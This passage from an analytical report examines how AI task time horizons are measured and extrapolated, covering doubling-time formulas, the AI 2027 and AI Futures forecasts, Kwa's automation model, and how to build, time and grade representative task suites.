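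This growth does not depend on one exceptional model. Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If Opus 5.5 had been the latest model, then at a slope of 0.6 the horizon would have doubled 3.9 times in eleven months, or once every 2.8 months.

A handful of projects could substantially change the starting score of 2.5%. If the best agent of 2025 had scored 5%, the doubling time to Fable 5.2 would be 2.9 months instead of 2.3. The conversion also assumes that all the projects are equally long. If their lengths vary a lot, the same rise in the score takes more doublings, so growth would have been faster than estimated.

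Other weaknesses could make growth look too fast. An agent that can't produce a certain type of file fails every project that requires it, however short, so a single improvement to the agent's tools can raise the score sharply. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort, which may have given it more computation per project than the agents of 2025 had. Developers have also had a year to train models on similar projects.

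Freelance work is also unusually well specified. A client who hires a stranger has to write down what the stranger needs to know and what counts as finished, while much of the work inside a company depends on things nobody has written down. The index is good evidence that horizons can grow quickly on whole projects judged by a professional standard, but it can't show how quickly they grow on work that couldn't be given to a freelancer.

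## Working out what the differences do to timelines

To project a date from a time horizon, a forecaster needs a target and a doubling time:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. In late 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the longest 50% horizon, at about 40 hours, or one working week. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long, which is 5.6 doublings away. The table shows how many months AI would need to reach three targets from 40 hours.

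| Target horizon | Doublings to go | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 | Months at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 | 14 | 41 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 | 40 | 113 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 | 63 | 179 |

Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, AI would reach a one-year task horizon in mid-2028 if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the recent rate Faisal reports for METR's suite. It would get there in early 2030 if they doubled every seven months, METR's original estimate, and in early 2036 if they doubled every 20 months, the rate for Tesla's self-driving.

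### What each choice costs in months

The same formula converts disagreements about the level of horizons into differences in dates. If one method gives horizons k times as long as another, their dates for any target differ by log₂ k doubling times.

| Difference | Factor | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 | 4 | 8 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 5 | 8 | 16 |
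| OpenAI's delegated research instead of METR's tasks | 17 | 15 | 29 |
| A domain with much shorter horizons, such as computer use | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| 99% success instead of 50% (logistic curve, slope 0.6) | 200 | 28 | 54 |

These delays can overlap, so it isn't always right to add them together. For example, the factor of 17 for OpenAI's work may partly reflect whose working hours count, so adding the delay for errors in human times could include the same problem twice.

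**An error in the level of horizons moves the forecast date for every target by the same number of months, while an error in the growth rate moves it more for targets further away.** Suppose a forecaster uses a doubling time of 3.6 months when the true one is 131 days, or 4.3 months. The forecast date for a horizon of one working month is then off by less than two months, and the date for a horizon of ten working years by six. If the true doubling time is seven months, the errors are 7 and 30 months. The human times and the success threshold are therefore worth checking first when the target is one or two doublings away, but the growth rate matters more than almost anything else when it is ten doublings away.

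The growth rate may also change before horizons reach a given length. The essay *METR Time Horizons* took the recent rate to suggest a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, even though it expected growth to slow. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months for one more year and then double every seven months, they will reach a working year in 28 months, compared with 20 months at the faster rate throughout and 40 at the slower one. A slowdown in the growth of computing power could cause a much longer delay. In one projection that ties horizon growth to OpenAI's expected computing power, 80% horizons reach one month of work seven years later than they would if the trend continued in a straight line.

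*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) projects dates for horizons of a day, a week, a month and a year from METR's data since 2023, which give a doubling time of 129 days. Its range of dates comes from refitting the line 10,000 times with randomly resampled models. That range is too narrow because it leaves out errors in the tasks and human times. The data also allow a check on the formula. The best model in the data, from April 2026, had a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours. At 129 days per doubling, the horizon should have reached 40 hours about five months later, in September, the month GPT-6 Astra came out. But 17.4 hours is above METR's reliable range, so the match with Astra's release may be luck.

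### The *AI 2027* forecast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with the scenario *AI 2027*, uses this formula to estimate when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". This system could do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, and the company could run 30 copies of it per human research engineer with 5% of its computing power.

Jurkovic and Lifland both started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. For the target horizon, Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work and Lifland chose ten years, which is 80 times as long. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the horizon were measured on real coding work and timed on the best engineers. He multiplied that by 20 because METR's tasks are cleaner than real work and its human times are longer than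 those engineers' times would be. His guess is close to the factor of 17 implied by OpenAI's 2026 figures.

Both forecasters put a probability of 40 to 45% on accelerating growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings then take D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months. The two targets are 10.0 and 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes:

| Growth | Months to 1.5 months of work | Months to ten years of work |
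|---|---|---|
| Steady, 4.5 months per doubling | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |

The disagreement over the target moves the forecast date by 28 months if growth is steady, but by only eight if growth accelerates, because the last doublings then happen so quickly. The choice between steady and accelerating growth moves Lifland's date by three years, and it depends on one number that the horizon data barely constrain.

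Lifland and Jurkovic then added four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release, and accounted for AI speeding up research along the way. Both got a median of 2027 from this method. Their overall forecasts, which allowed for factors outside the model, were 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

### The AI Futures model

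The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replaced this method in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) still extrapolates METR's 80% horizon, but against effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by gains in software efficiency. Horizons in the model therefore grow more slowly when growth in computing power or staff slows, and faster when AI speeds up research. The model's main milestone is an "automated coder", which could replace a company's whole coding staff.

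With Lifland's median inputs and accelerating growth, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI helps research before coding is fully automated. Assuming slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about another. Only about one year came from revised inputs, mostly those for horizon growth. Most of the delay therefore came from changes to what the forecasters added to the horizon extrapolation.

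The dates still depend heavily on the shape of the trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, had a median of late 2029 with accelerating growth. Assuming steady growth moved it to 2034, and adding a four-month doubling time brought it forward to 2030. The plain formula gives similar dates. Kokotajlo's target was an 80% horizon of three years, which is 13.8 doublings from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025. The formula reaches that target in December 2031 with the group's doubling time of 5.5 months, and in March 2030 with four months. The full model gives a later date for the 5.5-month case, presumably because the longer period includes more of the expected slowdown in computing power.

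The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how new horizon data change timeline forecasts. After METR's January revision and the measurement of Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the target horizon from three years to one. Lifland cut his doubling time to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, about eleven doublings short of a year. With steady growth, the shorter doubling time would bring Kokotajlo's forecast forward by about 16 months over those eleven doublings, and the lower target would bring it forward by about six more. His median moved by less than the sum of the two, as one would expect if later doublings take less time.

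### Forecasts that rely less on horizons

Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project made the horizon only one of three ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. The group's reasons were that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would do, and that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate. Of the other two methods, one extrapolates AI companies' revenue and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. All three gave similar dates, but this agreement is weaker support because the same people guessed the inputs to all three, though they tried not to look at the results while guessing.

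The forecasters trust uplift most. In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the projection formula applies again. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

The target matters much less here than it does for horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The starting point matters more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift today, and starting there would make the wait 44 months. Plausible starting values range widely because uplift has become hard to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls its own randomised trial of AI coding tools unreliable because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Staff surveys at Anthropic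 put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in spring 2026, but they rely on people's own estimates and sampled different groups.

Kwa went further and dropped the time horizon altogether. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures model. Kwa objected that in the larger model, the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets could by itself move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model relates the share of AI research that AI can do, f, directly to effective compute:

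f = 1 / (1 + exp(−v (ln X − ln E)))

Here X is the effective compute of the best AI, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. People do the remaining tasks, so research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 when AI does half of the tasks and 100 when it does 99%.

In a simplified calculation, the date when AI can do 99% of the tasks depends strongly on 1/v, which Kwa put between 1.5 and 4.2. Kwa also assumed that AI could do 25 to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that effective compute was growing 13-fold a year because software efficiency was growing fivefold and computing power 2.6-fold. With constant growth and the middle of these ranges, AI reaches 99% in about 5.7 years, or late 2031. It takes three years if 1/v is 1.5, and more than eight if 1/v is 4.2. In the full model,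 automation speeds up research, but software progress also gets harder over time and computing power grows more slowly after 2029. The full model's median date is in 2032.

Kwa's model avoids having to choose a target horizon, but it requires a guess about v instead. Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact year. The model is useful mainly as a check, because it gives a date in the early 2030s without assuming that horizon growth accelerates or that all of the work is automated.

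### Scoring a forecast from January 2026

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is one of the few horizon forecasts precise enough to score. Its median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Cotra set the median a little above the long-run trend in case the faster recent growth was real. The median implied one doubling every 5.8 months, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours.

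Opus 4.6, released three weeks later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, already half the forecast for December. In March Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. To get there from 12 hours, it would have to double every 3.5 months or less.

GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is already at the top of Cotra's January range. It also fits the March reasoning quite well, since a 12-hour horizon in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached 49 hours by mid-September. If growth continues from 40 hours at the same rate, a model released at the end of December would have a horizon of about 80 hours, twice the top of the January range and a little short of the March guess.

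The January forecast was too low because it assumed too slow a growth rate. Starting from the same five hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 64 hours by the end of December. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, implies a doubling time of about 3.3 months since Opus 4.5, slightly faster than the reported rate. But with the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler tested, Astra's true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, and at 17 hours the January median would look a little high.

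Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar change of mind about software engineering (SWE), after Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 beat its author's expectations. But the change applies only to software whose results are easy to check. Cotra makes the same distinction, noting that in March agents could already do some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler.

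### Whether a year-long horizon is the right target

Cotra also questions whether AI agents need a one-year horizon to take on year-long projects. A person can't usefully split an hour of debugging among colleagues, because each step depends on the one before. A month of software work divides fairly well, and teams nearly always break a year of it into smaller pieces. In the extreme case, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the work and others doing it.

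Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Dividing a six-month project into parts that don't require such understanding might itself be a two-month task. Even so, agents would then need a two-month horizon instead of a six-month one, which at the recent rate would shorten the wait from 17 months to 11 (3.1 doublings from 40 hours instead of 4.6). If agents could start managing large projects with an 80-hour horizon, the wait would be under four months.

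This argument rests partly on cost, because agents are cheap to run. They also don't get tired, so they can keep far more detailed records and plans than a human team would tolerate. That should make it possible to divide more projects into smaller tasks, and it could bring the target much closer than Lifland's ten years. But METR's tasks involve no teamwork, so horizons measured on them can't show how well agents would work together on a divided project.

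### Ten-minute horizons and ten-minute jobs

Experience so far suggests caution in projecting automation from horizons. In 2025, the best models had horizons of about an hour on METR's tasks, but people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less than an hour. Epoch AI's essay from that year, *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, gave three main reasons for this.

One reason to expect later automation was that horizons differ between domains. A single domain can be misleading. For example, a rough version of METR's method would have given the chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Another reason was that much real work needs success rates of 95% or more. Both reasons are differences in level, so they delay automation by a number of months that the formula can estimate. By mid-2026, horizons for computer use had reached 13 to 20 minutes, so the gap between domains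 is now a weaker reason.

The remaining reason is harder to convert into months. Real tasks depend on context that the AI doesn't have. A model answering an email about a job needs to be told whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. A model following up on a project needs a record of what people said in a meeting. A model with a longer horizon would still lack this information. Someone would have to record the conversations, solve the privacy problems and reorganise the work, and that depends on companies and social norms much more than on doubling times.

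Longer horizons may also save less human work than they seem to. METR (2026) points out that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often probably fails in more complicated ways that take a person longer to sort out.

### Waiting for the slowest skill

Most jobs need several skills, and AI can take over the whole job only when it has the last of them. Suppose a job needs year-long horizons in three skills. In coding, AI starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. In computer use it starts 50 times lower and grows at the same rate. In judgment it also starts 50 times lower, but doubles only every seven months:

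coding: 3.6 × log₂(2,000 / 40) ≈ 20 months

computer use: 3.6 × log₂(2,000 / 0.8) ≈ 41 months

judgment: 7 × log₂(2,000 / 0.8) ≈ 79 months

Full automation takes 79 months, and faster progress in coding would not shorten that unless it also sped up progress in the other two domains. If coding is half of the job and computer use another 40%, the formula in Kwa's model implies that the job goes twice as fast once AI does the coding and ten times as fast once it also handles the computer use. Large economic effects could therefore come years before full automation.

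Lifland and Jurkovic's second forecasting method treated the missing skills as a series of gaps to cross one after another. Besides longer horizons, it included handling large codebases, working without constant feedback and coordinating several projects. In months of progress at the 2024 pace, the median estimates were:

| Forecaster | Longer horizons | All other gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 16 | 17 |
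| Lifland | 18 | 25 |
| Professional forecasters (FutureSearch) | 13 | 62 |

The forecasters gave nearly the same estimate for horizons, but their estimates for everything else differed by a factor of almost four. The professionals' largest single gap was working without feedback, which they put at 18 months and Jurkovic put at three. Adding the gaps assumes that AI crosses them one at a time. If the skills improve at the same time, as in the example above, the date depends only on the slowest one, so the sums may overstate the time needed.

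Judgment is the AI research skill most likely to improve slowest, given the poor evaluation designs that Newsroom America reported. The AI Futures model treats this kind of skill separately, as "research taste", which must improve further after coding is automated. Kwa's model includes early research taste in the planning that coding already involves, so it adds no separate delay.

The evidence conflicts on which is right. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. But those tasks had verifiable answers, unlike METR's evaluation designs. The skill that is improving slowly may therefore be judgment on questions whose answers can't be verified.

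A skill that AI is slow to gain may improve faster later, because AI that speeds up coding and experiments also speeds up research into its own weaknesses. In the example, if faster research cut the doubling time for judgment from seven months to five, full automation would come after 56 months instead of 79. Nobody has measured a doubling time for judgment, so forecasters can only guess at it for now.

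## Building a representative set of tasks

After revising its task set in January 2026, METR wrote that the work had shown how important it is to define which tasks a horizon should cover. Until then, it had updated the set without rigid selection criteria. The original paper described the tasks as "datasets designed to capture skills required for research or software engineering", which gives a purpose but no rule for choosing new tasks.

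### Representative of what

Forecasting employment requires tasks that represent all paid work, most of which has nothing to do with software, while forecasting how soon AI will speed up its own development requires tasks from AI research and development. Kinniment and colleagues chose this narrower target for METR's update of November 2026. AI research and development includes a lot of programming, but also work such as choosing research directions.

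Judging whether a model is dangerous requires a different set of tasks. A representative sample of cybersecurity jobs would include plenty of routine work that has no bearing on whether a model could carry out an attack. The useful tasks are the few steps that an attacker could not manage without help, and averaging over many other tasks would hide how well the model does on them. Experts should choose these tasks by working through how an attack would go, rather than by random sampling, which suits the other two targets better.

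### How weights change the growth rate

The target determines how much each kind of work counts, and this alone can change the doubling time. Suppose that a task suite covers three kinds of work, each with a slope β of 0.6:

| Work | 50% horizon now | Doubling time | 50% horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 403 hours |
| B | 1 hour | 4 months | 8 hours |
| C | 10 minutes | 20 months | 15 minutes |

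The pooled success rate on tasks of length t is the weighted average of the three success rates:

P(t) = w_A p_A(t) + w_B p_B(t) + w_C p_C(t)

Here each w is a weight and each p is a logistic curve. The pooled 50% horizon is the task length at which P(t) is one half.

| Weights (A/B/C) | Pooled horizon now | After a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/30/20 | 5 hours | 41 hours | 3.9 months |
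| Equal | 1.5 hours | 8.4 hours | 4.7 months |
| 20/30/50 | 36 minutes | 2 hours | 7.0 months |

Every row uses the same models and results. Two researchers with perfect measurements could still report doubling times of four and seven months because they disagreed about how much each kind of work matters.

Pooling also makes the 50% and 80% horizons double at different rates, even when all the slopes are equal. With weights of 50/30/20, the pooled 80% horizon grows from 16 minutes to 61, doubling every 6.3 months instead of every 3.9. It grows more slowly because reaching 80% overall requires some success on the tasks where progress is slow, which reaching 50% hardly requires.

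If work on which AI improves slowly makes up more than half of the total, it eventually determines how fast the pooled 50% horizon grows as well. With 55% of the weight on work C, the pooled horizon could never exceed about 14 times the horizon for C, however good AI became at everything else.

### Listing and weighting the work

The obvious list of paid work in the United States is O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, began with all 18,786 O\*NET tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it covers the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

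Both groups left out much of the work that AI can't do. The MIT study used GPT-4 to screen the O\*NET tasks and removed the 37% on which GPT-4 estimated that AI would save less than a tenth of the time. That makes sense for a study of text-based work, but a horizon for all paid work would have to count the removed tasks as failures. The models in the MIT study succeeded on 60% of the tasks they attempted, which would be about 38% on the full list. To reach 50% on the full list, they would need to succeed on about 80% of the remaining tasks.

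That would change the horizon greatly. On the study's fitted curve, the success rate is 50% for tasks of about 100 hours and reaches 80% only for tasks of under three seconds, which are far shorter than any that workers rated. Neither figure is a sensible horizon. Even so, researchers have to decide which work to include before they fit a curve.

AI research has no equivalent of O\*NET. A company could sample tasks from its project trackers, or ask randomly chosen researchers at random times what they are working on. OpenAI's records of delegated tasks are a poor substitute, because researchers decide what to delegate.

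Tasks can be weighted by hours worked or by wages paid. Weighting by hours measures how much of people's working time AI could take over, and weighting by wages measures how much of the payroll. With wage weights, an hour paid at $100 counts four times as much as an hour paid at $25. *GDPval* uses wages to choose occupations but then takes 30 tasks from each, so an occupation with a large payroll counts no more than one that barely qualified. The MIT study's main curve counts each rated response once, which gives management about ten times the weight of construction.

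A third option is to weight tasks by how often people bring them to an AI. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) sampled a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and a million requests sent through its programming interface, mostly by businesses. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of the conversations and 46% of the business requests. These weights partly reflect what Claude is already good at, and they can change over time. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the average wage associated with tasks in Claude conversations fell from $49.30 an hour in January 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026, mainly because simple factual questions became more common. A growth rate based on usage would include such shifts along with any progress in the models.

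### Sampling by length and domain

A simple random sample would contain too few long tasks. Half of the MIT study's tasks take 2.75 hours or less, and only about a tenth take 25 hours or more, the range where the best models' horizons now lie. *GDPval* has the same problem, since three quarters of its 1,320 tasks take eight hours or less.

The solution is to divide the list into bands by task length, with each band covering tasks twice as long as the one before, and to draw the same number of tasks from each band. The weights can then restore the true proportions. Every domain needs tasks in every band, because if most of the long tasks came from one domain, a weakness in that domain would look like a weakness on long tasks.

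With 25 tasks in a band, the standard error of the success rate is at most 10 percentage points. Ten bands would cover lengths from 15 minutes to 256 hours, so five domains would need 1,250 tasks, over five times as many as TH1.1 has. Fewer tasks would be enough if the success curve is smooth, because results in one band then help estimate the success rate in neighbouring bands. But that assumption is least safe on long tasks, where little is known about the curve.

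### Timing people on long tasks

Human times are likely to be the largest expense. Suppose that four people, paid the $50 an hour that Lee gives as METR's minimum, attempt 25 tasks at each of four lengths (20, 40, 80 and 160 hours):

working time: 25 × 4 × (20 + 40 + 80 + 160) = 30,000 hours

cost: 30,000 × $50 = $1.5 million

That is 15 working years for one domain, and it assumes that everyone succeeds. Many professions also charge far more than $50 an hour.

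A cheaper design, costing about $300,000, would have experts estimate the length of every task but would time people on only a random fifth of the tasks. Comparing the estimates with the measured times would show how far off the estimates are. If individual estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of two, timing 20 tasks would determine the average error to within about 17%, and timing five tasks in the longest band would determine that band's average error to within about 36%. A 36% error in the longest band would change a 131-day doubling time, measured from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, by about eight days.

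The timed tasks have to be selected at random. For example, if METR has times only for the long tasks that people finished, those times may not be representative of the rest. Randomly assigning people to tasks within each profession would also prevent the bias that arises when stronger people tend to attempt harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test for.

The broader studies avoided this expense by asking people how long the work takes instead of timing anyone doing it. In *GDPval*, the professional who wrote a task reported its time, and other professionals checked it. In the MIT study, nearly all the workers gave their estimate after reading the AI answers, so a quick and fluent answer could have influenced how long the task seemed.

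### Scoring work that no program can check

*GDPval* shows how much human scoring costs. Professionals compared an AI model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. A grader's first look at a task took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. For the public subset of 220 tasks, each model produced three answers per task and three people graded each answer, making 1,980 comparisons per model. If each comparison took as long as a first look, grading one model would cost about $170,000.

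The graders also disagreed. Two experts gave matching verdicts about 71% of the time, when tossing coins would give about 50%. If each expert makes independent mistakes at a rate e, and ties are ignored, then:

2e(1 − e) = 0.29, so e ≈ 0.18

If graders are wrong 18% of the time, a model would need to do acceptable work on 96% of tasks to score 80%, while a model that does acceptable work on 50% of tasks would still score 50%. Noisy grading therefore shortens 80% horizons much more than 50% horizons. A majority vote among three graders would cut the error rate to about 8%, if their mistakes are independent.

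Automated graders are much cheaper, and OpenAI's agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But it was less reliable on work by OpenAI's strongest models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models tend to rate their own answers more highly. A grader that overrates every model equally might not change the growth rate, but one that overrates models more as they come to resemble it would make growth look too fast. Human experts would have to regrade a random sample of each new model's work to detect this.

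METR's researchers scored some of the tasks in its November update. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but thought much more work was needed. In-house scoring is practical for AI research because the evaluators are experts in it, but for nursing or law METR would have to hire graders, as OpenAI did.

### Replacing tasks without breaking the series

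A task suite needs longer tasks as models improve, and each addition may change what the trend measures. Statisticians who track consumer prices have a similar problem when products disappear from shops. They price the old and new baskets in the same period and use the overlap to join the two series.

In January, METR roughly joined the results from two task sets by keeping the TH1 horizons of the three oldest models. This is safe only if both sets give the same horizons, or horizons that differ by a constant factor. Neither was true of the models that METR tested on both sets.

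More overlap would help, but old models become unavailable. METR had to run GPT-4 0314 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models. A better plan is to write extra tasks, using the same sampling rule for all of them, and hold some in reserve. Every frontier model would attempt the reserve tasks while it was still available, even if it failed nearly all of them. METR would then already have the old models' results when it added those tasks to the suite.

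The reserve would need tasks much longer than current horizons. With horizons growing tenfold in a year, tasks that METR wrote at ten times the best model's 50% horizon would be at the new best model's 50% horizon a year later. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots, such as difficulty against length, whenever a suite gains longer tasks.

### What the broad samples found

None of the three broad studies meets all of these requirements, but each covers work that METR's suite leaves out.

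| | Patwardhan and colleagues | Mertens and colleagues | Appel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals' own work | O\*NET tasks, with examples written by GPT-5 | Requests from Claude's users |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks | 2 million transcripts |
| Human times | Reported by professionals | Reported by raters | Estimated by Claude |
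| Success judged by | Professionals in the same occupation | Workers with at least six months' experience | Claude |
| Main selection problem | Digital, fully specified work | Text-only work that fits in a short prompt | Users choose what to ask |

The MIT study has the widest coverage. Its raters gave more than 60,000 scores to answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. A score of 7 out of 9 or higher meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The length of task that the best models completed at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's suite.

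That figure is misleading, as Mertens and colleagues themselves warn, because success hardly depended on length. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length, which is about 0.08 for each doubling, far below METR's cut-off of 0.25 for a meaningful horizon. With so flat a curve, a tiny improvement moves the horizon a long way:

rise in log-odds per year: 0.08 × 12 / 2.7 ≈ 0.36

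doublings per year at METR's slope: 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6, or one every 20 months

The same improvement in success therefore gives a doubling time of 2.7 months or 20 months, depending on the slope. On METR's tasks, the 89-day doubling time since 2024 implies that log-odds on tasks of a fixed length rose by about 2.5 a year. **AI's doubling time was shorter on the MIT study's tasks than on METR's, even though its success rate improved about seven times more slowly.** Mertens and colleagues prefer the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

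The quality standard causes the same confusion. Requiring the quality of an average worker, instead of the minimum a manager would accept, cuts the 50% horizon on the study's pooled curve from about 100 hours to 2.6 hours. When the work must be better than an average worker's, the horizon's doubling time drops to 1.6 months, which looks like faster progress even though the failure rate takes longer to halve, 3.2 to 4.5 years instead of 2.2 to 2.8.

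It is still unclear why the curve is so flat. Mixing different kinds of work can flatten a curve. In the three-part example above, every kind of work has a slope of 0.6, but with weights of 50/30/20 the pooled slope around the 50% mark is only 0.28. Mixing can't be the main reason, because the curves are also flat for single models and within single occupational groups. The slope for computer and mathematical work, for example, is 0.09 per doubling. Mertens and colleagues calculate that errors in the reported times would have to be implausibly large, typically a factor of 5.5, to explain the gap from METR's data. They suspect that open-ended work behaves differently from METR's more deterministic tasks.

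The format of the test may matter more. Each prompt had about 150 words and included all the information needed, and each answer had at most 700 words. Raters estimated that the average computer and mathematical task took 20 hours, but an answer of that length seems unlikely to contain 20 hours of programming. Much of the reported time may have been spent gathering facts that the prompt supplied. Mertens and colleagues point out that 84% of answers had fewer than 600 words, which suggests that the limit had little effect on the models' performance. However, a short answer may still be a poor test of a long task.

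*GDPval* is a better test of long work because it asks for complete spreadsheets, slides and reports. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the human expert's 12.5% of the time and GPT-5's 39% of the time, a rise of 1.5 in log-odds over fifteen months. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the horizon would have doubled every six months. If they fall by 0.3, it would have doubled every three months, close to the 2.7 months between the same two models on METR's TH1.1. A win rate also differs from a success rate, because a model exactly as good as the experts would win about half the time on tasks of every length and so would have no 50% horizon.

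The Economic Index comes closest to measuring a horizon in everyday use. For business requests, success fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on those of five hours or more, crossing 50% at 3.5 hours. For conversations, extrapolation puts the 50% point at about 19 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in use at the time, was about two hours. The 19-hour figure partly reflects the user's help, since people in a conversation can correct mistakes and break a long job into steps.

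The Economic Index is especially unsuitable for measuring growth because users choose which tasks to give Claude. They avoid requests that they expect to fail, which lengthens the measured horizon. When a better model comes out, they may bring it harder versions of the same work. Appel and colleagues note that a more capable model might therefore show no improvement on this measure. The doubling time calculated from two editions could then be infinite, even if Claude had improved quickly between them.

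### One pooled horizon or several

There is a good case for not pooling horizons at all. If they differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, as METR expects, an average describes hardly any of it. In the example with 50/30/20 weights, the pooled horizon reaches 41 hours after a year, but a fifth of the work still has a horizon of 15 minutes. An employer who relied on the pooled figure would greatly overestimate what AI can do in that fifth.

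Reporting a separate horizon for each domain makes each estimate less precise. If METR divided 228 tasks equally among ten domains, each would have about 23, and the interval around each horizon would be roughly three times as wide on a logarithmic scale. People could also quote whichever domain suited their argument. Anyone forecasting total employment or output would still have to combine the domains, and without published weights, each reader would have to guess them.

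The best compromise is to publish the horizon and slope for every domain, and to state the weights used to calculate any pooled figure. Readers who care about wages, hours or AI research could then apply their own weights to the same curves. They couldn't recover the curves from a single pooled horizon, because many combinations of fast and slow domains could produce the same figure. With a limited budget, it would be better to measure three or four domains well, including at least one outside software that is scored by people, than to spread the same number of tasks thinly over the whole economy.
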